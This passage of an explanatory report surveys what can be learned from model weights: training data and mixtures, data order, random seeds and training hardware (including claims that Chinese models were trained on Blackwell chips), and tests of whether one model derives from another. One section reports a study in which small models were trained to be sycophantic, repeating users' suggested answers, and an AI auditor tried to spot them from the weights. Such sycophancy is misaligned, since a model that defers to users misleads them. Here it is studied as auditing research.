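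The EU's Court of Justice also has a pending case in which a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, accuses Google of training its Gemini models on news articles. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), the court's adviser recommends leaving the questions about training unanswered, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The Gemini chatbot can retrieve articles from the web while answering, so an answer that repeats an article may not have come from the weights. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, Szpunar also thinks the exception for text and data mining generally allows training on protected works, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

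## What do the weights show about the make-up and order of the training data?

Extracting a chapter of a novel from a model reveals almost nothing about the rest of its training data. An auditor may want to know what kinds of text the developer used, in what proportions and in what order. The answers can be short, since ten whole percentages that add up to 100 take at most 42 bits to write down, and the order of six training stages takes fewer than 10. They are difficult to read from the weights, however.

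Most methods so far are for fine-tuned models whose base model is public. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights leaves only the change that fine-tuning made. If the developer doesn't name the base model, the analyst first has to identify it with a separate test.

### Searching for texts that explain the change

The reconstruction attacks on image classifiers start with noise and adjust every pixel a little at a time. That doesn't work for text, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore search a public collection for existing texts that could have caused the change in the weights. (Morris also led the capacity measurements in the second section.)

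They reason that the first steps of fine-tuning should move the weights roughly towards where they end up. If θ₀ is the base weights, θ_f the fine-tuned weights and ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) the gradient of the loss on a text x, the score of that text is

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

The score is high if a training step on x would push the base model far in the direction that fine-tuning took it.

Picking the texts with the highest scores works badly because many of them are nearly the same. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning raised both by 1, so the difference is (1, 1). Two similar news stories would each push the weights by (2, 1) and score 3. A third text would push them by (0.5, 1.5) and score 2. Together, the two news stories push the weights by (4, 2), which is slightly off the direction of the difference. One news story and the third text push them by (2.5, 2.5), which is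 exactly along it. Morris and colleagues therefore add texts one at a time, looking for a set whose combined push points along the difference.

Gradients change during training, and the analyst has no checkpoints from the middle of the run. Morris and colleagues therefore make artificial ones by averaging the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. To save computation, they use only the last layer's gradient and compress it to 4,096 numbers. The method also needs a correct answer for each text to compute a loss. For classifiers, they use the fine-tuned model's own labels as the answers.

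The main experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of a classification task. Then 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages were selected, and a fresh copy of the base model was trained on them and tested for accuracy on the original task.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: four news topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
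| DBPedia: 14 kinds of subject | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB: positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Choosing the highest-scoring passages for AG News gave only 48.0%, well below the 65.6% from random passages. The fine-tuned model labelled the random passages too, so the improvement from 65.6% to 80.1% comes from how the passages were selected. But the 65.6% depends heavily on those labels, which anyone could get by querying the model. Morris and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs and picked the best version using a validation set, which an outsider might not have.

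The method also worked on a model trained to continue text. Perplexity, the measure used here, is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. With Llama-3.2-3B, random texts gave a perplexity of 3.3, selected texts 2.3, and the real data 2.0. The abstract says the real data were web pages from a collection called MSMARCO, but the results section describes MSMARCO as the collection the method searched. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the method reached 2.61, while taking the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so using the weight difference added almost nothing over this much simpler rule.

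The selected texts can give good results on the task without closely resembling the real ones. For AG News, vocabulary overlap with the real data was 85.0% for selected passages, compared with 82.3% for random ones. The distance in meaning from the real data was 1.07 for selected passages and 1.11 for random ones, while a set made up entirely of real training examples scored 0.685 in a separate check. In the Llama experiments, neither measure changed noticeably. The search finds texts that teach a model something similar, much as different sets of images can satisfy the equation behind the reconstruction attacks. Such texts are useful to a competitor who wants to imitate the model, but a copyright holder can't use them as evidence that a particular text was in the data.

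The weights may indicate what kind of text the developer used. In a test of various text collections, the AG News classifier reached 79.2% with selections from Wikipedia but only 36.3% with selections from short film reviews. All three classifiers did best with texts from the source of their training data. But Wikipedia came within 2.6 points of the true source for AG News and within 0.9 for DBPedia, so an analyst comparing collections could easily pick the wrong one.

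Morris and colleagues also mixed the real training examples into the collection. The selection did better on both accuracy and distance as the share of real examples grew. They suggest that an analyst could use the method to find leaked training data, though neither measure counts how many of the selected texts were real.

### Estimating the mixture

An analyst who knows which kinds of text to expect can use gradients to estimate their proportions in the training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst has the base and fine-tuned weights and a small labelled sample of each kind of text, or domain. The samples must come from the same source as the training examples but needn't include any of them.

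WARP also creates artificial checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned weights. At each checkpoint, it measures how far a training step on each sample text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ_t) · (θ_f − θ_t) / ‖θ_f − θ_t‖

where θ_t is the checkpoint and the division removes the effect of its distance from the final weights. Averaging the scores within each domain gives a table with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint. A domain that made up much of the training data should have high scores.

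An analyst can turn this table into proportions in two ways. The simpler way is to average each row, exponentiate the averages and scale the results to add up to 1. The other is to fine-tune many copies of the base model on mixtures she chooses, then train a small network to predict the mixture from the table.

Huang and colleagues tested both on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. They used four datasets and treated each class, such as a news topic or a review rating, as a domain. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The errors below are averages over the four datasets. An error of 0.046 means that the estimated share of a domain was off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

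| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares for all domains | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, added up by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| WARP, trained network and real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Real checkpoints gave worse estimates than artificial ones made by averaging the two sets of weights. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training runs are noisy, while averaging gives a smooth path that is easier for the network to make estimates from.

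WARP and membership inference are closer in accuracy than the averages suggest. For each model, membership inference was more accurate on two of the four datasets. On BERT, the simple version of WARP had a higher error than membership inference, although the paper claims that this version beats every baseline. On GPT-2 Small with ten Yahoo topics, the best version of WARP had an error of 0.063, hardly better than the 0.069 from assuming that every topic had an equal share.

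The test may also have been easier than the real problem. A classifier trained mostly on sports stories learns to answer "sports" more often, so the mixture of classes probably leaves a particularly clear trace in its weights. A language model trained on web pages, code and scientific papers doesn't output these categories, so it can't develop the same bias. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether a straight line between two sets of weights is still a useful substitute for the actual training path after several phases of training.

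The most serious limitation for an auditor is that she must supply the list of domains. The estimated shares always add up to 1, so if the developer used a kind of data that isn't on her list, WARP will divide that data's share among the listed domains.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can leave a difference that an analyst can interpret without any sample of the data. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, as the analyst. He fine-tuned three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M on the same questions in the same order. Each question came with an answer suggested by the user. In each pair, he trained one model to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the user's suggestion (sycophancy).

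Claude received the weights of two models at a time and had to identify the sycophantic one. It could do calculations on the weights but couldn't run either model. It chose correctly in all six attempts, two for each of three pairs. The size of the differences between the two models didn't show which was sycophantic, so Claude calculated how strongly each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) would copy answer labels such as "A" or "3". In one model of each pair, heads in the late layers copied labels much more strongly, and a model needs to copy labels to repeat a suggested answer.

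Six correct answers out of six is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because both attempts on each pair pointed to the same head. Counted by pairs, guessing would get all three right 1 time in 8. Claude also knew that one of the two models was sycophantic and only had to choose which. An auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for would have a much harder task.

Kundu was repeating experiments by Takehi and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed this test in all four attempts. He cautions that Claude's version may have been easier, because Claude also had the vocabulary and the table of token vectors.

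The results were reversed when the question was what text a model had trained on. According to Kundu, Takehi and colleagues trained three small language models, one each on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. They removed the layers that connect the network to characters and gave Astra only the middle of each model. Astra named the right language in all six attempts, two per model, though Kundu notes that the original report included no grading rules or controls.

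He trained three similar models, whose middle layers had about 7.1 million weights each, and asked Claude about each model five times. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers are no evidence that it could read the language from the weights. The weights did contain some evidence. Claude estimated from them that the Python model used 75 to 100 distinct characters and the other two 26 to 38. That difference fits the many symbols in computer code, but Claude explained it away.

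Claude made similar mistakes with small image generators that Kundu had trained to draw circles, squares or triangles. In 11 of 21 attempts its answer was handwritten digits, a very common choice of training data for small networks. It did better with networks that play Atari games, naming the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It did this partly by recalling published lists of what each byte of the console's memory means. Kundu concludes that inferring training data from weights mostly doesn't work yet with this model. The two studies used different networks, so Astra's success may still be real, but six attempts on three models are too few to establish how reliable it is.

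### Which data came later

To find out in what order a model learned things, an analyst can run it on text and look at its activations, the numbers each layer computes. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that these numbers vary with how recently the model trained on a subject.

The researchers began with questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about these people in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each. They then asked the model what each string meant, using a wording that hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning data, and recorded its activations.

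The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, could distinguish the first group from the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't seen in its own training. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, particularly the early ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe was right about 85% of the time.

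The probes still worked at most positions in the text when Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared people from early and late groups for whom the model's confidence and the size of the activations were similar. This suggests that the signal is not just the model being more confident about what it learned recently. The researchers don't know what causes the signal, which makes it hard to predict when it would mislead an analyst.

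Training a probe requires examples whose order is known, which an outsider won't have. She could perhaps fine-tune the same base model on her own data, find the direction in which recent subjects differ from older ones, and look for it in the suspect model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide some support for this. They calculated the direction from two fine-tuning runs, and it also correctly ordered the groups from two other runs on different data. They suspect that the direction already exists in the pretrained model. If so, it might also help date pretraining data, but they haven't tested that.

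Repeated training can make the order misleading. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the six groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so a subject's position depends mainly on when the model was last trained on it. The groups around it sometimes changed places too. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also made it appear more recent, and they expect that a large enough imbalance would put groups in the wrong order.

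Training on mixed data after the six stages weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily remove it. The researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all the groups shuffled together. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the sixth fell from over 90% to about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With more natural names and more varied sentences, it fell from about 80% to 60%. Most of the drop came in the first few passes, after which the accuracy stayed nearly level. When the groups were shuffled together from the start, the probe did no better than guessing.

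This limits what an analyst could learn about pretraining, where developers usually draw each batch at random from the whole dataset. These probes probably couldn't recover the exact order of the data, although an analyst who has that order from the developer's records may be able to use it to identify a model. The probes are more likely to help determine the order of separate phases, such as whether a model learned about a subject in pretraining or in a late round of fine-tuning. Even that is an extrapolation from models with at most 8 billion weights and an artificial dataset.

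The signal is also much weaker for individual examples than for subjects. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included the same people in two training stages but asked different questions in each. A probe identified which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and after mixed training it did no better than chance.

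## Do the weights show the random starting values and the hardware?

If some of a model's random starting values remain in the finished weights, an analyst may be able to work out the seed and the type of chip that generated them. Developers often don't say which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it covers.

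In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue used surviving starting values to argue that four Chinese companies had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China.

If some weights still have their starting values, an analyst can test each candidate seed by regenerating just those values, which takes very little computation. Repeating the training with one seed after another, as mentioned in the second section, is only necessary if training has altered every weight.

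### How a graphics processor fills in the weights

Developers train most models on graphics processors (GPUs) and often generate the starting values on them too, using the software library PyTorch. PyTorch's generator, Philox, turns a seed into long sequences of seemingly random numbers. A GPU divides this work among its processing units, called streaming multiprocessors. Each unit of a recent Nvidia chip runs up to 2,048 threads in parallel, and each thread fills in starting values at regularly spaced positions.

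Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example of how the seed determines the sequence of random starting values, while the number of workers determines where each value goes. With 48 workers, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the first one puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the number of processing units in each family of chips. Multiplying that number by 2,048 gives the number of threads for a large set of weights.

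| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads | Positions the first thread fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | 1; 270,337; 540,673 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 1; 303,105; 606,209 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 1; 311,297; 622,593 |

The layout shows only the number of threads, so an analyst can't use it to tell a B200 from a B300. The first 270,336 positions are the same on all these chips because each thread is still on its first number, so an analyst needs surviving values from later positions.

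### Why some starting values survive

A row in a language model's embedding table gets a gradient only when its token appears in the input. Many vocabularies include tokens that never appear in the training data, such as those a developer reserves for later use. The rows for these tokens have zero gradient at every step, so they can keep their starting values through the whole run. Their rows in a separate output table do change, because the model gives every token some probability and training lowers it for unused tokens.

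Other weights change during training but can still slightly resemble their starting values. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For 25 million weights, that is 0.0002. A correlation of 0.01 between those weights and a candidate set of starting values would be 50 standard deviations from zero.

### Six trillion combinations

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that matched the published weights, then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search. With so many attempts, some unrelated combinations will match fairly well by chance, and he estimates that the best would reach about 8 sigma. This estimate is cautious, since a bell curve gives only about a 0.4% chance that any of six trillion unrelated combinations would reach 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell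 models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reports reached 20 sigma.

He also ran unmodified PyTorch on physical chips. The search had found the same seed for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on H800 chips, and for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values of V3, and a Blackwell B300 did not. For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. The H100 reproduced none of the rows exactly. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

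This test is well designed because both models used the same seed and each chip reproduced only one of them, which a general similarity between DeepSeek's models couldn't explain. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 preserved rows he tested. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes these matches as very high correlations, which is a weaker claim than exact equality.

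The developers of 24 models had publicly disclosed the hardware used for training, and DePue's method agreed with all 24 disclosures. If the trials were independent, this result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. One of the models he checked was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model's weights match the 152 processing units expected for that chip.

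### Which models match Blackwell

| Developer | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Model that matches Blackwell | Possible Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
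| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

These six training runs aren't all independent. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests that it may be K3 with further post-training. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, another Moonshot model, comes from the older Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches a B200 or B300, which suggests that Moonshot added that part later on newer hardware.

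The newest models DePue could analyse from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in its weights.

### From the first chip to the training cluster

The matches identify the chip that generated the starting values. A developer can generate them on one machine and train the model on others, so Unemployment Labs says the evidence supports but doesn't prove the claim that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. A developer would have little reason to obtain scarce chips just to generate random numbers, which any GPU can do quickly. The same shift at four companies makes it likely that they used Blackwell for at least some training. But the matches don't show how many chips they used, because a single borrowed server would leave the same pattern as a cluster of thousands.

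The study therefore estimates cluster size from the amount of arithmetic in training instead. DePue multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens and by six, which gives the approximate number of operations. He then divides by the number of operations one chip could do in the assumed training time, usually two to three months, at 35% of its maximum speed. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. For Kimi K3 it gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000.

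Press accounts give larger numbers than Unemployment Labs' study. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* reports 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for five training runs. The best estimates in Unemployment Labs' table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* says some clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, while Unemployment Labs' text gives $150 million to $200 million for the largest ones. At the study's price of $70,000 per chip, 3,000 and 4,500 chips would cost $210 million and $315 million, which roughly matches Financial Express' range, so both outlets may have used the same earlier version of the study. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) says that Unemployment Labs revised the report on 12 November and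 isn't confident in its chip counts.

A chip from AMD, Nvidia's competitor, could also have produced the layouts. The AMD MI300X normally uses 304 processing units, but when DePue restricted one to 148 and then to 152, it reproduced both Blackwell layouts. Nvidia and AMD chips differ slightly in their arithmetic, so 377 of the preserved values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash would come out differently on the two makes. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. DePue couldn't rule out AMD in this way for the other five models, but he considers it very unlikely because someone would have had to set up the chips in the same unusual way across the cluster. The US also restricts exports of this AMD hardware to China, so the companies' access to it would still need explaining.

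### Where the chips were

The weights contain no evidence of where the chips were or who owned them. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data centre outside China, a common way for Chinese companies to get computing power. Tom's Hardware found no general ban on renting Blackwell chips abroad. Kasanmascheff adds that US licensing rules can apply to hardware exported to companies outside China if their headquarters or parent company is in China. Unemployment Labs doesn't claim that anyone violated export controls.

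The pattern can still help to assess competing accounts of the hardware used. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had used GB300 chips in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* cites a different account from the news site The Information, which reported that Moonshot connected eight-chip Blackwell servers across data centres belonging to two Chinese firms. Eight-chip servers usually contain B200 or B300 chips, which have 148 processing units. The pattern in Kimi K3's weights matches 152 units, which fits Kratsios's account better. This is weak evidence because Moonshot could have initialized the model on one system and trained it on another.

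DeepSeek had faced a similar allegation before. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers had dismantled Blackwell servers in other countries and shipped the chips to China. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China’s DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips ‘far-fetched’*. Nvidia wasn't responding to DePue's study. The Vanguard found no comment on the study from any of the four Chinese companies in the sources it reviewed.

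### Replication and concealment

DePue published the study himself, and outside checks are limited. Soha reports DePue's claim that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found data for five sets of weights in the public code repository, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. At that point, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff says DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request.

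The method also depends on the developer not trying to defeat it. If the developer generates the starting values on a CPU, there is no GPU layout to find. After training, the developer can also overwrite the rows for unused tokens with new random numbers without changing how the model handles ordinary text. This would remove the exact matches, though faint correlations might remain in other weights.

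Faking the pattern should also be easy. The number of threads determines the layout, so software running on other hardware can arrange numbers as a Hopper chip would. A developer could use these numbers as the starting values and train on Blackwell. The lack of a Blackwell pattern is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use Blackwell, particularly now that the method is public. DePue found no recognizable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but that alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek removed one.

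### Testing for the seed's effect on outputs

An analyst can also look for traces of the starting values in a model's behaviour. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained language model. About 20% of the tokens in its vocabulary accounted for its top prediction on 80% of the inputs. The tokens it predicted most often depended on the seed.

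Training changes these preferences enormously but doesn't completely erase them. To test whether two models share an origin, Tong and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Give both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of text. This prevents them from recalling anything they memorized.
2. For each model, find the outputs with the lowest average scores, and keep those that appear on both lists.
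3. For each of these outputs, rank the random inputs by how strongly they favour it in each model, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
4. Compare these correlations with ones computed from pure noise. If they are significantly higher, with a p-value below 0.01, conclude that the models are related.

The method uses the low-scoring outputs because training affects them less. For each output, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between an untrained model and its trained versions is only about 0.006. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone produces values of around 0.007, so a single output is not enough to detect the correlation. Averaging over 100 outputs would reduce the chance variation to about 0.0007 if the outputs were independent, and a correlation of 0.006 would then be clearly detectable.

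Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. Each trained model matched its own starting point, with p-values from about 0.007 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Models from different seeds didn't match, even when the data and their order were identical; the lowest p-value for such a pair was 0.035. Four other methods of comparing models, some of which use the weights directly, failed to connect the trained models to their starting points.

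When Tong and colleagues trained one of their models further on computer code, the test still matched it to the original, while all four other methods failed to. For models derived from Llama-2-7B, the evidence was weaker after more training, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after 1.8 billion extra tokens and 0.002 after 500 billion.

These later comparisons don't isolate the effect of the seed because they start from an already trained model, whose descendants also inherit preferences it learned from data. The direct evidence that the seed has a lasting effect comes from the small models, and 10 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of what developers use today. However, Tong and colleagues found that the correlation settled at a stable level during training.

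The paper's method compares two models and doesn't output a seed number, despite the words "which seed" in the subtitle. An analyst could check a claimed seed by generating the untrained model from it and running the comparison, but this wouldn't prove much unless the developer had committed to the seed in advance. Trying every possible seed wouldn't identify an unknown one, because around 43 million of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds would pass wrongly at a threshold of 0.01. The same threshold would produce about 20,000 false matches in a collection of 2 million unrelated models.

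### Optimizer and settings

Researchers have also tried to infer the training settings. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2018) trained thousands of small classifiers of handwritten digits with different settings, then trained another model to predict settings such as the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the batch size from a classifier's answers. *Classifying the Classifier* (Eilertsen et al., 2020) took a similar approach but made the predictions from the weights. Later work looks for compact descriptions of the weights that can be used to predict many properties of a network at once.

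Such a predictor can only choose among the settings it was trained on, and it needs many comparable networks with known histories. Nobody can afford to train thousands of large language models for this purpose, so success with small classifiers is weak evidence that the method would work on large language models.

Surviving starting values give a more direct clue about weight decay. Common forms of weight decay multiply every affected weight by 1 − learning rate × c at each step, where c is the strength of the decay, so even a row that never receives a gradient would shrink. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and c = 0.1, it would shrink to about 13.5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. The 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that matched bit for bit hadn't shrunk at all, so DeepSeek probably didn't apply weight decay to them. If a row has shrunk, an analyst who knows its starting values can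 calculate the total effect of the decay, but can't work out the learning rate, c and the number of steps individually.

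## Can the weights show that one model was built from another?

It is easier to tell from a model's weights whether it was built from another model than to recover its training data or seed, because fine-tuning starts with a complete copy of the existing model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Two models that start from different random values end up with very different weights, even if they are trained on the same data.

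The cosine is a common measure of similarity between two lists of weights. To compute it, an analyst multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the total by each list's norm (the square root of its sum of squares). Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and unrelated random lists with as many entries as a large weight matrix have a cosine very close to 0.

Unrelated models can score higher than chance would predict. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured a cosine of 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independently trained model of the same design, and 0.158 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. An analyst should therefore compare a suspicious score with the scores of other unrelated models rather than with chance. The cosine between Llama 2 and its own chat version was close to 1, far higher than for any unrelated pair.

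### Disguising a copy

A thief can destroy this similarity without changing what the model does. In Llama models, each feed-forward layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The matrices G and U each turn x into a longer list, σ is a fixed function applied to every number, ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position, and D turns the result back into a short list. Each position in the longer lists is a hidden unit, with its own row in G, row in U and column in D. If the thief moves all three to a new position, the output stays the same, because D adds up the units' contributions and their order doesn't affect the sum. A Llama-2-7B layer has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits.

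The thief can also multiply a unit's row in U by 10 and divide its column in D by 10. The two changes cancel.

Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public models, each fine-tuned from a different base. This reduced each model's cosine similarity to its base by more than 93%.

### A p-value from shuffled copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses the same reordering to build a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. By this definition, two models initialized with different seeds are independent even if they trained on identical data. A model distilled from another's outputs also counts as independent if it started from fresh weights.

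The test relies on a symmetry of training. A developer draws the starting values of every hidden unit from the same distribution, and standard algorithms such as Adam update a unit according to its weights and gradients, whatever its position. If someone swapped two units' starting values and repeated the run, the final weights would be the same with those two units swapped. Every shuffled copy of a finished model was therefore as likely an outcome of training as the model itself. The analyst can use this without any retraining:

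1. Compute the similarity between model A and the suspect, for example from the distance between their weights.
2. Make 99 copies of A, each with its units in a new random order.
3. Compute the similarity between each copy and the suspect.
4. Rank the true similarity among all 100 values. First place gives a p-value of 0.01, and thirtieth place gives 0.30.

If the suspect is unrelated to A, it is no more likely to resemble A's actual order than any other order, so all 100 ranks are equally likely. The p-value is therefore exact. The membership tests in the third section could achieve this only with random strings planted in advance. The test requires no assumptions about how the suspect was trained, so A's owner can run it without trusting the suspect's developer.

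The assumptions about the training algorithm A are mild. An algorithm that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate them, but developers have little reason to use one. Zhu and colleagues give a more general version of the proof to cover dropout, which switches off random units during training. The two models must have the same architecture.

With 99 copies the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster statistic. They pair each hidden unit in A with the most similar unit in the suspect and check whether the pairs occupy the same positions. If the suspect was fine-tuned from A, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, so a standard formula for rank correlation gives the p-value directly. They then combine the p-values from all layers.

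The tests covered 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of these pairs were related. For all 69, the distance test gave its lowest possible p-value, 0.01, and the faster test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, near the smallest number the software could represent. One related model, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on. P-values for the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

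Earlier researchers had found the distance between weights unreliable because some related pairs of models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Ranking each pair's distance among the distances for shuffled copies probably fixes this by giving each pair its own scale. Comparing the models' outputs didn't work, because CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 by that measure than two independently trained models did.

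Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, with different seeds and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a relationship, so similar training alone didn't produce a false positive.

A tiny p-value rules out independent starting values, but it does not prove that one model was built from the other. Two developers who run the same public code with its default seed could start from identical weights. Tong and colleagues, whose work the previous section described, found that a faint effect of the seed can survive training. Such a pair might therefore also produce a tiny p-value, though the two models would probably be less similar than a model and its fine-tuned version.

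### Matching the units twice

Shuffling the hidden units of a stolen model defeats the first test, because the units no longer pair up by position. To handle possible shuffling, Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that runs both models on the same text. Each hidden unit produces two series of numbers, one from G and one from U. The analyst pairs the units of the two models using only the numbers from G, then again using only those from U.

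If a thief moves unit 1 to position 7, both pairings will match unit 1 in the original with unit 7 in the copy, because moving a row of G without the corresponding row of U would change the model's output. In unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance. The test measures how well the pairings agree, so the order the thief chose doesn't affect the result.

Zhu and colleagues could not prove that every possible disguise leaves the two pairings in agreement, or that the result is an exact p-value. It behaved like one on the 141 unrelated model pairs, with values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. All 69 related pairs again scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷, but 141 unrelated pairs can only confirm error rates down to about 1 in 141, so such a score can't be taken as a literal probability.

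To simulate someone trying harder to hide a copied model, researchers took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 feed-forward layers in turn with a new one twice as wide. Each new layer started from random weights and learned to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still detected the relationship in every replaced layer, with the weakest p-value around 10⁻²⁶. The test can therefore respond to a layer that has only learned to imitate the original, so a match in one layer doesn't prove that its weights were copied.

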